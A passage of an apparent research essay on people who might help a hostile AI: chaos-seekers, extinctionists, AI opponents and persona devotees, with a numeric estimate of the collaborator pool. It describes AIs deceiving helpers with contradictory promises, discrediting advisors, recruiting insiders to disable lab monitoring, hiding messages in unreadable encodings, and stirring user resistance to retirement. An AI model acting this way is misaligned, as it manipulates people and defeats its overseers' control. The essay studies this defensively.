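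Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from an easy means of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destructive people such a catastrophe would require. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from one person to a million, where each of the six steps is a factor of ten. Halving the residual moves it log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.3 of a step, or 5% of the scale. On a three-step scale, from one person to a thousand, the same change would cover 10%.

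Ćirković, an astronomer who wrote a reply to Bostrom, nevertheless proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation and "deprogramming", and also proposes mapping dangerous technologies in advance. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a 5% cut in the risk of losing civilisation would be an excellent result for a cheap programme, even though nobody could rely on it as the main defence.

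Persuading sympathisers not to help a hostile AI is more effective when few of them can provide what it needs. If any of a thousand sympathisers could rent it a server, persuading 500 to refuse still leaves 500 candidates. But if it needs rare access that only two sympathisers have, persuading one halves the number of candidates and persuading both leaves none. Bostrom makes a similar point about technologies that only a few specialists can use at first. He suggests that screening applicants to the relevant laboratories more closely could help for several years.

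### The need for chaos

Surveys can give a rough idea of how common destructive wishes are. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a scale for what they call the need for chaos, "a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of order and established structures". They think it arises when people who crave status feel that society has pushed them aside. Such people may prefer overturning the social hierarchy to rising within it.

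In *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (2021), Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues used the scale in representative surveys of 12,250 people. About 5,000 were in the United States, 5,100 in Britain, and just over 1,000 each in Canada and Australia. Respondents rated seven statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers, and settled on four groups. The table gives each group's average score.

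| Statement, shortened | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a kick from natural disasters abroad | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Fantasises about a disaster killing most people so that a few can start again | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Thinks society should burn to the ground | 1.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Thinks "let them all burn" about institutions | 1.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
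| Would tear institutions down and start over | 2.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Needs chaos to avoid boredom | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Sometimes feels like destroying beautiful things | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 6.6 |

The High Chaos group made up 3% of the British sample, 5% of the American, 8% of the Australian and 10% of the Canadian. The share of Rebuilders ranged from 8% in Canada to 13% in Britain. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest Rebuilders want to replace the present order with something better, because they are fairly hostile to institutions but have almost no wish to destroy beautiful things.

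Some reports give higher figures. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* puts the share of Americans who desire chaos at about 15%, which matches the combined share of the American Rebuilders and the High Chaos group. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that in an early survey 40% of respondents "did not disagree" with letting political and social institutions burn. That 40% includes anyone who chose the neutral answer, so it is weak evidence of how many people want those institutions destroyed.

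Even the High Chaos figures may be too high. All seven statements are worded in the same direction, so a respondent who agrees with everything looks like an extreme nihilist. In a later American survey, the scale's developers added statements worded in the opposite direction and got a similar spread of scores, which suggests that a habit of agreeing doesn't explain most of the result. Joke answers are harder to rule out. Members of the Medium Chaos group in Britain and the United States tended to admit they didn't take surveys seriously, and if three in a hundred British respondents had chosen the most extreme answers as a joke, they would account for the whole British High Chaos group.

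Members of the High Chaos group said they were more likely than others to join an illegal protest in the next few years. On a scale from 0 to 10, Americans in the group rated their likelihood about 2.8 points higher than the Low Chaos group did, after the researchers adjusted for things like age, personality and ideology. The gap in Britain was only 0.9 points. Rebuilders in both countries scored less than half a point above the Low Chaos group. An illegal protest can be as mild as sitting in a road, which is far less extreme than helping to destroy civilisation.

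Chaos-seekers don't share a political programme. They were more often young, male and without a degree, and members of the High Chaos group more often placed themselves on the right. But the only consistent policy preference Arceneaux and colleagues found among them was opposition to immigration. A movement would have trouble uniting such people, but a hostile AI could talk to each one separately about their own complaint.

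### An attacker who wanted life to end

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism.

According to a recording and a website that investigators linked to Bartkus, he resented being brought into existence without his consent. The website advocated what it called "pro-mortalism", the view that it is better for death to come sooner, and expressed hope for ridding the planet of life. It is a violent view related to antinatalism, the belief that having children is wrong, which most antinatalists hold peacefully. Prosecutors alleged that another man, Daniel Park, shared Bartkus's views and had sent him materials for the bomb. Park died in custody before trial.

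The case against existence has a more respectable form, which philosophers have long debated with little danger to the public. Lavazza and Vilaça mention scholars who see human extinction as a possible solution to the Earth's problems, because it would end the evil and suffering that people cause. The usual replies are that life also contains a great deal of good and that most people want to go on living. An extinctionist may answer that if nobody existed, nobody would miss the good things, whereas the suffering of people who do exist is real.

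Bartkus fits Bostrom's description of somebody whom punishment can't deter, since he was willing to die. His case also shows how little such a person can usually do. He wanted to end all life but damaged only one clinic, with the help of one man who allegedly agreed with him. According to the criminal complaint, he also consulted an AI chatbot about explosives, but it was only a source of information. He might conceivably have helped an AI that offered to achieve his goal.

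### Anger at AI companies

Many people with a grievance involving AI today blame the companies that make it. British Columbia, for example, has sued OpenAI. In November 2025, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of a threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to nonviolence.

Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone might still help a hostile AI, because the two may have an enemy in common. If the AI's developer is trying to shut it down, an act that damages the developer could suit both of them, as it suited the AI and the technician who would enjoy thwarting the company whether or not he got paid. An AI that wanted help from someone who fears AI would have good reason to pose as a whistleblower. If it did, he would be helping it unwittingly, and a warning might be enough to stop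 him.

Other opponents of AI might knowingly help a hostile one. One could reason that governments will act only after a serious accident, and that a small disaster now would prevent a large one later. His motive would be humane, but he would be relying on a hostile AI to keep the disaster small. An advisor could point out that he has no way to make it do so.

People who have lost work to AI are a less obvious case. A dismissed illustrator may hate AI systems and the companies behind them equally, and want neither to win. But if he still had a password that could hurt his former employer, he might not care much whether a hostile AI used it.

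### Whether this AI would bring about the future the helper wants

Nearly all these people are relying on a prediction about what a particular AI would do if it succeeded, and a true warning that the prediction is wrong could still dissuade them.

The successionist's doubtful belief is that this AI is worthy. His advisor could review what he knows about it, which may be little more than what it has told him. If it has lied to its developers or threatened people, that is some evidence about how it would rule. He may reply that a captive has to lie to escape, and Karnofsky's account suggests that this reply could stay plausible for a long time. Even after AIs had set up their own headquarters, outsiders might see that they wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things but be unsure of the full scale of the threat. A sympathiser could therefore still interpret their actions as a struggle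 for freedom.

An extinctionist who helps a hostile AI may be more surprised by the result than any other collaborator. An AI that overpowered humanity might keep people alive because they were useful to it. If it then created huge numbers of new minds that could suffer, the world would contain far more suffering than before. Someone like Bartkus would consider this the worst possible result. Human extinction alone would not satisfy him either, because most animals would remain.

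A Rebuilder wants a better society to follow the collapse, so he needs the AI to leave people enough freedom and resources to build one, which it probably wouldn't do. Those in the High Chaos group seem harder to dissuade, because destruction itself appeals to them. But if Petersen and colleagues are right that thwarted ambition underlies the need for chaos, many of them hope to gain power and status once the present order has gone. Under an AI that had defeated everyone, they would permanently have as little of either as the rest of us.

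An advisor can seldom prove any of this, because it doesn't know the hostile AI's goals and the developer may not either. It can show the helper that he doesn't know them, which is enough to dissuade a successionist who needs to be 70% sure of them before helping, but not one who needs to be only 14.5% sure. Meanwhile, the hostile AI will have described whatever future the helper finds attractive.

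Tailored promises can contradict each other. If an AI tells a successionist that machines will inherit the Earth, a Rebuilder that small human communities will, and an extinctionist that nobody will, it is deceiving at least two of them. Each of them sees only his own conversation, and so does his advisor. If users allowed their advisors to compare the promises, the contradiction would be easy to spot and would be good evidence against all of them, including any that happened to be true. But a helper told to keep the conversation secret would first have to break that secrecy, and a committed believer might refuse.

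None of this would stop a man who wants a catastrophe for its own sake, doesn't care what follows, and correctly believes the AI will cause one. His advisor could tell him nothing about the outcome that would make him want it less.

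## People devoted to an AI persona

Someone devoted to an AI persona may have no opinion about the future the AI would bring about. They want one character to survive, be free, or stay with them. These are the "believers" in the half-serious essay on human traitors. There was little evidence about them when that essay appeared, but there is more now, mostly because in August 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model that many people had grown fond of.

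### How people become attached

A chatbot is available at any hour, will discuss one subject indefinitely, and tends to agree with its user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because its replies had become too flattering. The same month, ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past conversations. Some users described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) thought this feature had helped bring their personas to life.

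Users build much of their attachment to an AI persona by confiding in it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises two studies by Skjuve and colleagues of people who used Replika, a companion chatbot. The first interviewed 18 users and found that feeling accepted by the chatbot without judgement was important to how the relationship developed. The second followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that the relationships mostly grew gradually, although people differed a lot in how much they disclosed. Each disclosure gives the chatbot more to respond to and makes it more tiresome to start again with a different chatbot.

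The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research in which OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Their conversations had more emotional content, and sometimes included pet names and talk of AI consciousness. The research doesn't show that the chatbot caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use it more.

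Attachment becomes a reason to act when the persona seems to need something. People do things for a friend in danger that no stranger could pay them to do, and those who love a persona see it as a friend in danger when it says it is about to be deleted. It doesn't have to offer them money or convince them of a theory to get their help.

### Affection, dependence, belief and breaking rules

Four things often get mixed up in discussions of these users:

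- **Affection.** He enjoys the persona's company and would miss it.
- **Dependence.** He relies on it so heavily that his work, health or relationships suffer.
- **Belief in its consciousness.** He thinks there is someone there who can be harmed.
- **Readiness to break rules for it.** He would lie, steal or hurt someone on its behalf.

Any of these can occur without the others. A widow may chat every evening with a character she regards as fictional, and a philosopher may suspect that an AI is conscious but feel no warmth towards it. Even someone who would break rules for a persona isn't necessarily a willing collaborator, because the rules might be trivial, such as a ban on sharing accounts.

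The best-known figures are about dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week and about 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The signs include an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a user's real-world relationships, well-being or obligations, so mere fondness for ChatGPT shouldn't count.

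The estimate draws on ChatGPT's actual traffic, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, that small changes in method can change the result a lot, and that its detection has to tolerate some false positives. A weekly figure also can't show whether the same people are counted each week. And because the estimate covers only ChatGPT, it misses anyone devoted to a persona on another service.

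*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Sentience Institute's nationally representative surveys of Americans in 2021 and 2023, which had 3,500 responses in total. About one in five people thought that some AI was already sentient, meaning able to have experiences. Some 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported banning it. A person can consistently hold both views, just as someone might oppose breeding an animal that was bound to suffer but still want to protect any that existed.

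These are the most representative data available on the subject, but answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and the questions weren't about a persona the respondent knew. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared the institute's 2024 sample with one from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members still gave substantially different answers, so studies that recruit this way may misjudge what the public thinks.

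Taken at face value, the share of Americans who think some AI is sentient is more than 100 times the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. The comparison is rough because the populations differ, but it suggests that most people who believe in AI sentience aren't devoted to an AI. Neither figure measures what people would do for an AI.

### What people did to keep GPT-4o

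On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, for most ChatGPT users. At the launch OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described practical reliance on it, for instance in a creative business, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public.

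Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model people were mourning, sorted the posts into categories. Of the 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, about 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The most common reason was trust or an ongoing relationship, given in 37% of those posts, or about 15% of all classifiable posts. Users' rights and the lack of an equivalent replacement were nearly as common.

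Nearly half of the classifiable posts contained a demand. A post could contain more than one, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| What the posts demanded | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility | 46% |
| Continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to unwanted changes in the model's behaviour | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they get | 20% |
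| An end to the stigma around AI relationships and the people in them | 13% |
| Rights, welfare or ethical treatment for people or AIs | 12% |
| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, or the means to run the model independently | 4% |
| Compensation | 1% |

The categories are still provisional. Wu has checked only the sorting by reason, on 200 posts with one human coder, so the shares in the table could change.

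People circulated petitions, wrote testimonials, and asked for an archived copy or published weights, as one would expect from unhappy customers. Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention rights (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to mention grief. So part of the anger was about being overruled, which people also feel when a website changes its layout.

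The protests are good evidence that thousands of people will campaign for an AI model by lawful means. They provide very little evidence about the rare person who would break the law for one, since somebody planning to steal a model is unlikely to post about it on social media.

The episode can also be read in a more worrying way. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models, relays one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. This can happen without the model intending it. Withdrawing a model is one of the main controls a developer has, and users' affection makes that harder to do. Lopez adds that whether or not GPT-4o's return was an accident, future models will learn that the tactic works.

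But the complaints worked only for a while. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, at a higher level than in August, and OpenAI retired it anyway. A company that believed a model was dangerous would presumably care even less about complaints.

### Spiralism and personas that spread

Lopez's essay describes people who do more than ask a company for their persona back. She read hundreds or possibly thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit, and found a pattern that became much more common in April 2025. A user reports that an AI, usually GPT-4o, has "awakened". He soon starts posting on its behalf, and eventually the AI writes nearly everything he posts.

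Many of these pairs then begin a project. Some share prompts meant to awaken similar personas elsewhere. Others save a description of their own persona so it can continue on another company's model, or publish manifestos they hope will end up in the training data of future AIs. Still others campaign for AI rights, which Lopez considers the most legitimate of the projects. Much of this has a religious flavour. The personas talk constantly about spirals, recursion and awakening, and she calls the loose set of beliefs "Spiralism".

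This evidence is anecdotal. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guesses that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in all. She found the recorded cases by looking for the pattern, so they can't show how common it is, and some of the posts may be role-play. Drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism seemed to her to make a case more likely. To her surprise, romantic or sexual role-play with AIs didn't.

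Lopez calls the harmful cases "parasitic" because the persona spreads while its user ends up worse off, often with false beliefs about his own importance. One reader objected that these people may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow beings in trouble, which would make them misguided altruists. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of it and the AI had also inflated their sense of their own importance. Another reader asked what data supported her impression that most cases were harmful, and she doesn't really have any. *Immunodeficiency to Parasitic AI* would extend the term to any AI that uses people as a means to its own goals, whether or not it distorts their sense of reality.

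Lopez describes an exchange in which two users were passing messages between their AIs when the AIs switched to an encoding that people can't easily read. The users apparently kept carrying the messages, though nobody was paying them to. When Lopez decoded the messages, she was glad to find the AIs committing themselves to non-violence. But the users presumably didn't know that, so they were in much the same position as a money mule who prefers not to ask where the money comes from.

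### Whether anyone has harmed others for an AI

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was the first person to become famous for taking an AI's side. In 2022 he said publicly that LaMDA, the company's language model, might be self-aware, and published conversations with it. Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* credits him with alerting the public to the prospect of living with sentient AIs, though it notes that scientists and philosophers generally wouldn't agree that LaMDA was sentient.

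Lemoine broke his employer's rules for an AI's sake, so in a sense he passed the last of the four thresholds. But he did it openly, under his own name, and by trying to persuade people. He acted in good faith, and there is no sign that he wanted to help an AI against anybody. He behaved like a whistleblower, and most people would want an employee to speak up if he sincerely thought his company was mistreating someone.

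The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, is suing Google over his son's death. This is the family's account, which no court has tested. Legal Newsline's *Lawsuit* reports the claim that Google's chatbot Gemini told Gavalas that it was fully conscious, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it. In late September 2025 he went to the area around Miami airport in tactical gear, carrying knives. According to WTOP News' *Lawsuit alleges Google’s Gemini guided man to consider ‘mass casualty’ event* (2026), his mission was to intercept a truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. The truck never came, and he killed himself a few days later.

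WTOP News quotes Google as saying that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that it told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. If the family's account is right, he was prepared to hurt strangers for an AI persona, and the main reason he didn't was that there was no truck. Even then, it would be odd to call him a willing collaborator, because he seems to have been severely deluded and nothing suggests that Gemini had a plan of its own that the mission would have served.

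Other violence involving chatbots has had different motives. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her, allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. By their account, he had come to fear his mother, and he wasn't trying to do anything for ChatGPT. The other devoted users described here, including James, mostly harmed themselves or nobody.

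### When the persona is already the advisor

A paid helper or a successionist may welcome a second opinion from an advisor, but someone devoted to a persona often already gets his second opinions from the persona. He asks it about his job, his health and his family, and it has more information about him than a newly installed advisor could have. When the advisor warns him about the persona, he takes the warning as a stranger's criticism of his closest friend.

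The persona can also discredit critics before they speak. The complaint in the Gavalas case alleges that Gemini told Gavalas his father was a "foreign intelligence asset". Someone who believes that about his father will take anything the father says against the AI as confirmation.

A companion can do similar damage without outright slander by predicting the advisor's warning. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that her companion is hostile, and her new advisor tells her that it is. If she would expect this warning 80% of the time with a hostile companion and only 5% with a harmless one, she should now put the chance at 64%. But if the companion had told her months ago that companies build these advisors to turn people against AIs like itself, and she believed it, she might expect the warning 60% of the time even with a harmless companion. The same warning would then raise her estimate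 only from 10% to 13%, though her reasoning is correct in both cases.

This suggests that the advisor should rely on evidence she can check for herself. It could show her places where the companion has contradicted itself, or put her in touch with someone who used to have a companion like hers. Something similar worked for James. The advisor should probably also avoid telling her that she is deluded or that her companion is only software. About one in eight of the #keep4o posts that made a demand objected to such language, and she might not talk again to an advisor that began with it.

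It would be easier if the advisor had been there first, but users could then become attached to the advisor itself. An advisor that is always available, remembers everything and hears its user's secrets has most of the features that make people attached to a persona, and some users will come to love it. This is fine as long as the advisor is trustworthy, and may even make its warnings more persuasive. But if its developer found a serious flaw and had to withdraw it, the developer might face a campaign like #keep4o to save a system meant to protect people from such attachments.

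Occasional truthful reminders from the persona itself are not enough to protect the user either. Haber.ba's *Nova tužba za Google*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*'s review of the transcripts, reports that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was an AI engaged in role-play, then continued the story. By continuing, it undermined a correct warning from the source he trusted most.

### If the hostile AI is only imitating the persona

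A request could also come from a hostile AI pretending to be a persona that somebody already loved. This might not be hard, because a persona can be surprisingly portable. One reader of Lopez's essay claims to have called up the same character on ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, all made by different companies.

Whether exposing the imitation would stop the helper depends on what he thinks the persona is. Lai draws on research by Jaime Banks, who studied users of the companion app Soulmate when it shut down. Some thought they could recreate their companion on another service. Others saw it as bound to that app and grieved for it as though it had died.

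Rui's friend is in the second group. If an AI claimed to be Rui and an advisor could show that it wasn't running on GPT-4o, she would know it was an impostor and would probably be furious. Until then, she would have been helping it unwittingly. An advisor can be very useful here because checking where a message comes from is a technical task, and the advisor doesn't have to argue with her about her love for Rui.

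Someone who thinks of his companion as a pattern that can move between machines is harder to persuade. By his standard, a hostile AI that reproduces the pattern well enough may be his companion. The advisor could still point to the companion's character. If she was always gentle and now wants him to help hurt people, either this isn't her or something has gone badly wrong with her. In both cases, loyalty to the companion he knew is a reason to refuse.

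The devotee might answer that people should stand by each other when they change. Parents sometimes hide a son from the police without believing he is innocent. A devotee who reasons this way and understands what the AI is doing to others is a fully willing collaborator, and he has no mistaken belief about the AI's identity for the advisor to correct.

### Caring about an AI without taking its side

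Most attachment to AI personas never comes close to this. Many of the interviewed Replika users found the relationship rewarding and felt better for it. Some #keep4o posters said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety or depression. This is only their own testimony, but there is no particular reason to think they were lying. Lopez, who is more alarmed than most, says the effects range from preventing suicide to causing it.

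Concern for the welfare of AIs is also a serious moral position. If a system can suffer, its suffering matters, and nobody can yet say with confidence which systems can. Lopez argues that even if each of these personas counts, in expectation, as only 0.01% to 0.1% of a person, there are so many of them that together they could carry the moral weight of millions of people. At 0.1%, a billion personas would carry the weight of a million people. A sceptic can reply that the result depends on a percentage nobody knows how to estimate, and that a model trained on human writing would complain of loneliness whether or not it felt any.

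Neither argument gives anyone a reason to help a hostile AI. A person who cares about AIs because they might suffer has the same reason to care about the people a hostile AI would hurt, and there is much less doubt that people can suffer. This kind of concern is impartial, whereas the devotion that a hostile AI could exploit is to one persona in particular. It would be a mistake to treat the 38% of Americans who support rights for sentient AI as a recruiting ground, much as it would be to suspect vegetarians of sabotaging farms. (A few animal-rights activists do break into farms, of course, and there may one day be an equivalent for AIs.)

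Taking the concern seriously might even deprive a hostile AI of one of its better appeals. Lai suggests that companies plan for a model's retirement with archives, optional access to old versions, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. If a developer had credibly promised to store every retired model, and a persona begged its user to save it from deletion, his advisor could tell him that it wasn't going to be deleted. He would then have less reason to do anything reckless, though storage alone wouldn't console a user who wants to keep talking to the persona.

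## How large the pool might be

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people would knowingly help a hostile AI. Searches in October 2026 found no survey on this either, although pollsters have asked Americans about AI for years. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such polls, lists questions about whether AI is safe, what it will do to jobs, and whether governments should regulate it. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll, half of the respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. The poll didn't measure how either group would respond to an attractive offer from a dangerous AI.

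Anyone who wants to estimate the pool's size therefore has to start from guesses and check them against what people have done in roughly similar situations. The estimate will be very uncertain, but making it shows which guesses matter most.

### Multiplying four guesses

A simple estimate has four parts:

useful collaborators = people the AI can reach × share willing in principle × share of those who would act × share of those with useful access

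The first three parts define the pool, and the fourth narrows it to members who could do something the AI needs. The table works through three illustrative cases. Each starts from 5 billion people, a round figure for the number an AI could contact online.

| Case | Willing in principle | Would act | Have useful access | Pool | Useful collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |
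| Middle | 1% | 1% | 1% | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| High | 5% | 5% | 5% | 12.5 million | 625,000 |

The high case gives 12,500 times as many useful collaborators as the low case, though no single input looks implausible. Willingness and the share who would act each vary by a factor of 50, and access varies by a factor of five (50 × 50 × 5 = 12,500). With the other inputs held at their middle values, increasing willingness from 0.1% to 5% raises the estimate from 500 to 25,000. Varying the share who would act has the same effect, while varying access raises the estimate only from 5,000 to 25,000.

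The first two shares account for most of the spread only because the table gives access such a narrow range. Access depends on the task, and for an AI that needs something specific, it could easily matter more than everything else in the calculation. If half of the people in the middle case's pool could rent a server, the AI would have 250,000 candidates for that job. If it wanted someone who could switch off the monitoring at a leading AI laboratory, and 5,000 people in the world could do that, the share with access would be one in a million, and the same pool would contain an average of 0.5 candidates.

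Each share also applies only to people who have passed the step before. This matters because people who are fascinated by AI are more likely to work on it. If members of the pool were ten times as likely as other people to work at an AI laboratory, the AI would have ten times as many useful collaborators there from a pool of the same size. Careful hiring would reduce that number.

### What people have done for foreign powers

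Espionage is probably the best-recorded example of people with rare access knowingly helping an outsider against those who trusted them. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences. Of these, 67 began in 1990 or later, about 2.6 a year.

To turn this into a rate, we need to know how many people could have done the same. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, counts 4,243,937 people who were eligible for a security clearance in October 2019. About 2.95 million of them had access to classified information. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. If 4.2 million is typical, about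 0.6 per million eligible people began spying each year, or about one in 55,000 over a thirty-year career.

In the table above, the share who are both willing and ready to act is one in a million in the low case, one in 10,000 in the middle case and one in 400 in the high case. The espionage rate falls between the low and middle cases.

The career rate probably understates the share of people who would spy if asked. Herbig could count only known cases, and some take decades to come to light. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an American arsenal, passed documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 2008. If nine spies went undiscovered for each one in the records, the career rate would be about one in 5,500. Most people with clearances also never receive an offer from a foreign government, whereas a hostile AI might be able to approach all of them. And the government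 has screened them, at least partly to keep out people who might spy.

Other errors could make the estimate too high. A growing share of the offenders Herbig counted held no clearance, so they don't belong in a rate for people who did. Her count also includes leaks to the press and breaches of export law, and only 78% of the recent group committed classic espionage. The biggest difference between spying and helping a hostile AI is that a spy usually helps a country of other people, some of whom he may love. Fewer people would probably help a hostile AI, but nobody has tested this.

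Herbig also reports data on motives, giving each motive as a share of all the motives recorded. The table below uses her counts to give the share of spies who had each motive. Many had several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
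| Wish to please someone | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Money was the most common motive throughout, but by the last period nearly half of the spies had divided loyalties and a third wanted to please someone. An AI persona that a user already loved could make good use of that last motive. Coercion was rare, which suggests that a hostile AI might do better with offers than with threats. (It may also mean that people report blackmail before they do any spying.)

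In the most recent group, 60% volunteered. Protective advisors tend to look for suspicious approaches from outside, but a volunteer makes the first approach himself, so his advisor would have to notice what he was writing.

Even a willing spy may be wrong about whom he is helping. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave secrets to a friend who paid for his trips to Las Vegas. Bergersen believed the material was going to Taiwan, but it went to China. He knew he was breaking the law, so he appears in the records as a spy, but by the definitions used here he was an unwitting helper of China. Some people who helped a hostile AI would presumably think they were helping a company or a government.

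### Occupation and informers

People living under an occupier have collaborated at much higher rates than people with security clearances. Close to 4% of Dutch voters had supported the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party, before the war. *Dutch National Socialist Party (NSB) (in numbers)*, from NIOD, the Dutch institute for war studies, reports that the party had about 27,000 members in June 1940, a month after the German invasion. Membership peaked at just over 75,000 in the third quarter of 1941, or roughly 0.8% of a population of about 9 million. Norway's equivalent party, led by Vidkun Quisling, reached roughly 1.5% of the population.

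Party membership is a poor measure of collaboration, though. Some members probably wanted a job or a quiet life and did little for the Germans, while many officials and businessmen helped the Germans without joining. More importantly, the Germans had already won when most members joined. They controlled the police and could hand out posts. A hostile AI still hiding on rented servers would have far less to offer.

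East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 170,000 to 190,000 unofficial informers in its last years, a little over 1% of a population of about 16 million. They agreed to report in secret on colleagues, friends and sometimes family, which is closer to what a hostile AI might ask for. But the Stasi was part of their own government and could help or ruin their careers. Some informers agreed under pressure, which makes them closer to coerced helpers than to willing ones.

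These cases suggest that around one person in a hundred will collaborate with a power that already rules them. So even the high case, where one in 400 would act, seems possible for an AI that had taken over a country. For an AI that hadn't, the espionage figures seem a better guide, and they suggest the middle case is reasonable or somewhat too high. But espionage rates can't establish how many people would help an AI, and an error of a factor of ten in either direction wouldn't be surprising.

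### From opinion to action

The calculation separates people who are willing in principle from people who would act, because research on terrorism has found a very large gap between the two. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, describe this gap with two pyramids. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom. Above them are those who sympathise with it, then those who think violence for it is justified, and at the top those who feel personally obliged to take part. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and may be near the top of one and at the bottom of the other.

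McCauley and Moskalenko illustrate the gap between thought and action with polls of Muslims in the United States and Britain. At least 5% said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which they project to mean about 50,000 adults. They estimate that perhaps hundreds take part in jihadist action, and conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda*, a plan for a research review, likewise puts the share of radicalised people who commit violence below 1%. The gap also exists outside politics and religion. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a survey in which as many as 91% of college students reported having had homicidal thoughts.

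This supports putting the share who would act at 1% or less, as in the low and middle cases. But there are reasons to think the share could be higher for a hostile AI.

Terrorism demands more of a person than helping a hostile AI might. An attacker has to be ready to kill, and will probably die or go to prison. A hostile AI may only need someone to rent a server or leave an account unlocked, and a person who would never plant a bomb might do either.

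Many people with radical opinions have no practical way to act on them. Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, spent months praising jihad on the internet but did nothing else. Then Jordanian intelligence officers sent him to Pakistan to make contact with al-Qaeda, and he killed several CIA officers in a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan. He wrote that he would be ashamed not to take the bomb vest once it was offered (McCauley, 2020, *The ABC Model*). If a hostile AI gave thousands of sympathisers a similar opportunity, more than 1% of them might act.

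The calculation also misses some potential collaborators, because it counts only people who are already willing in principle. McCauley and Moskalenko point out that many people join in violence without holding radical ideas, for example because they love someone who is already involved, want status, or get drawn in by small steps. Such a person could sincerely tell a pollster that he would never help a hostile AI, and then help one when someone he loved asked him to.

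### Why a survey would mislead

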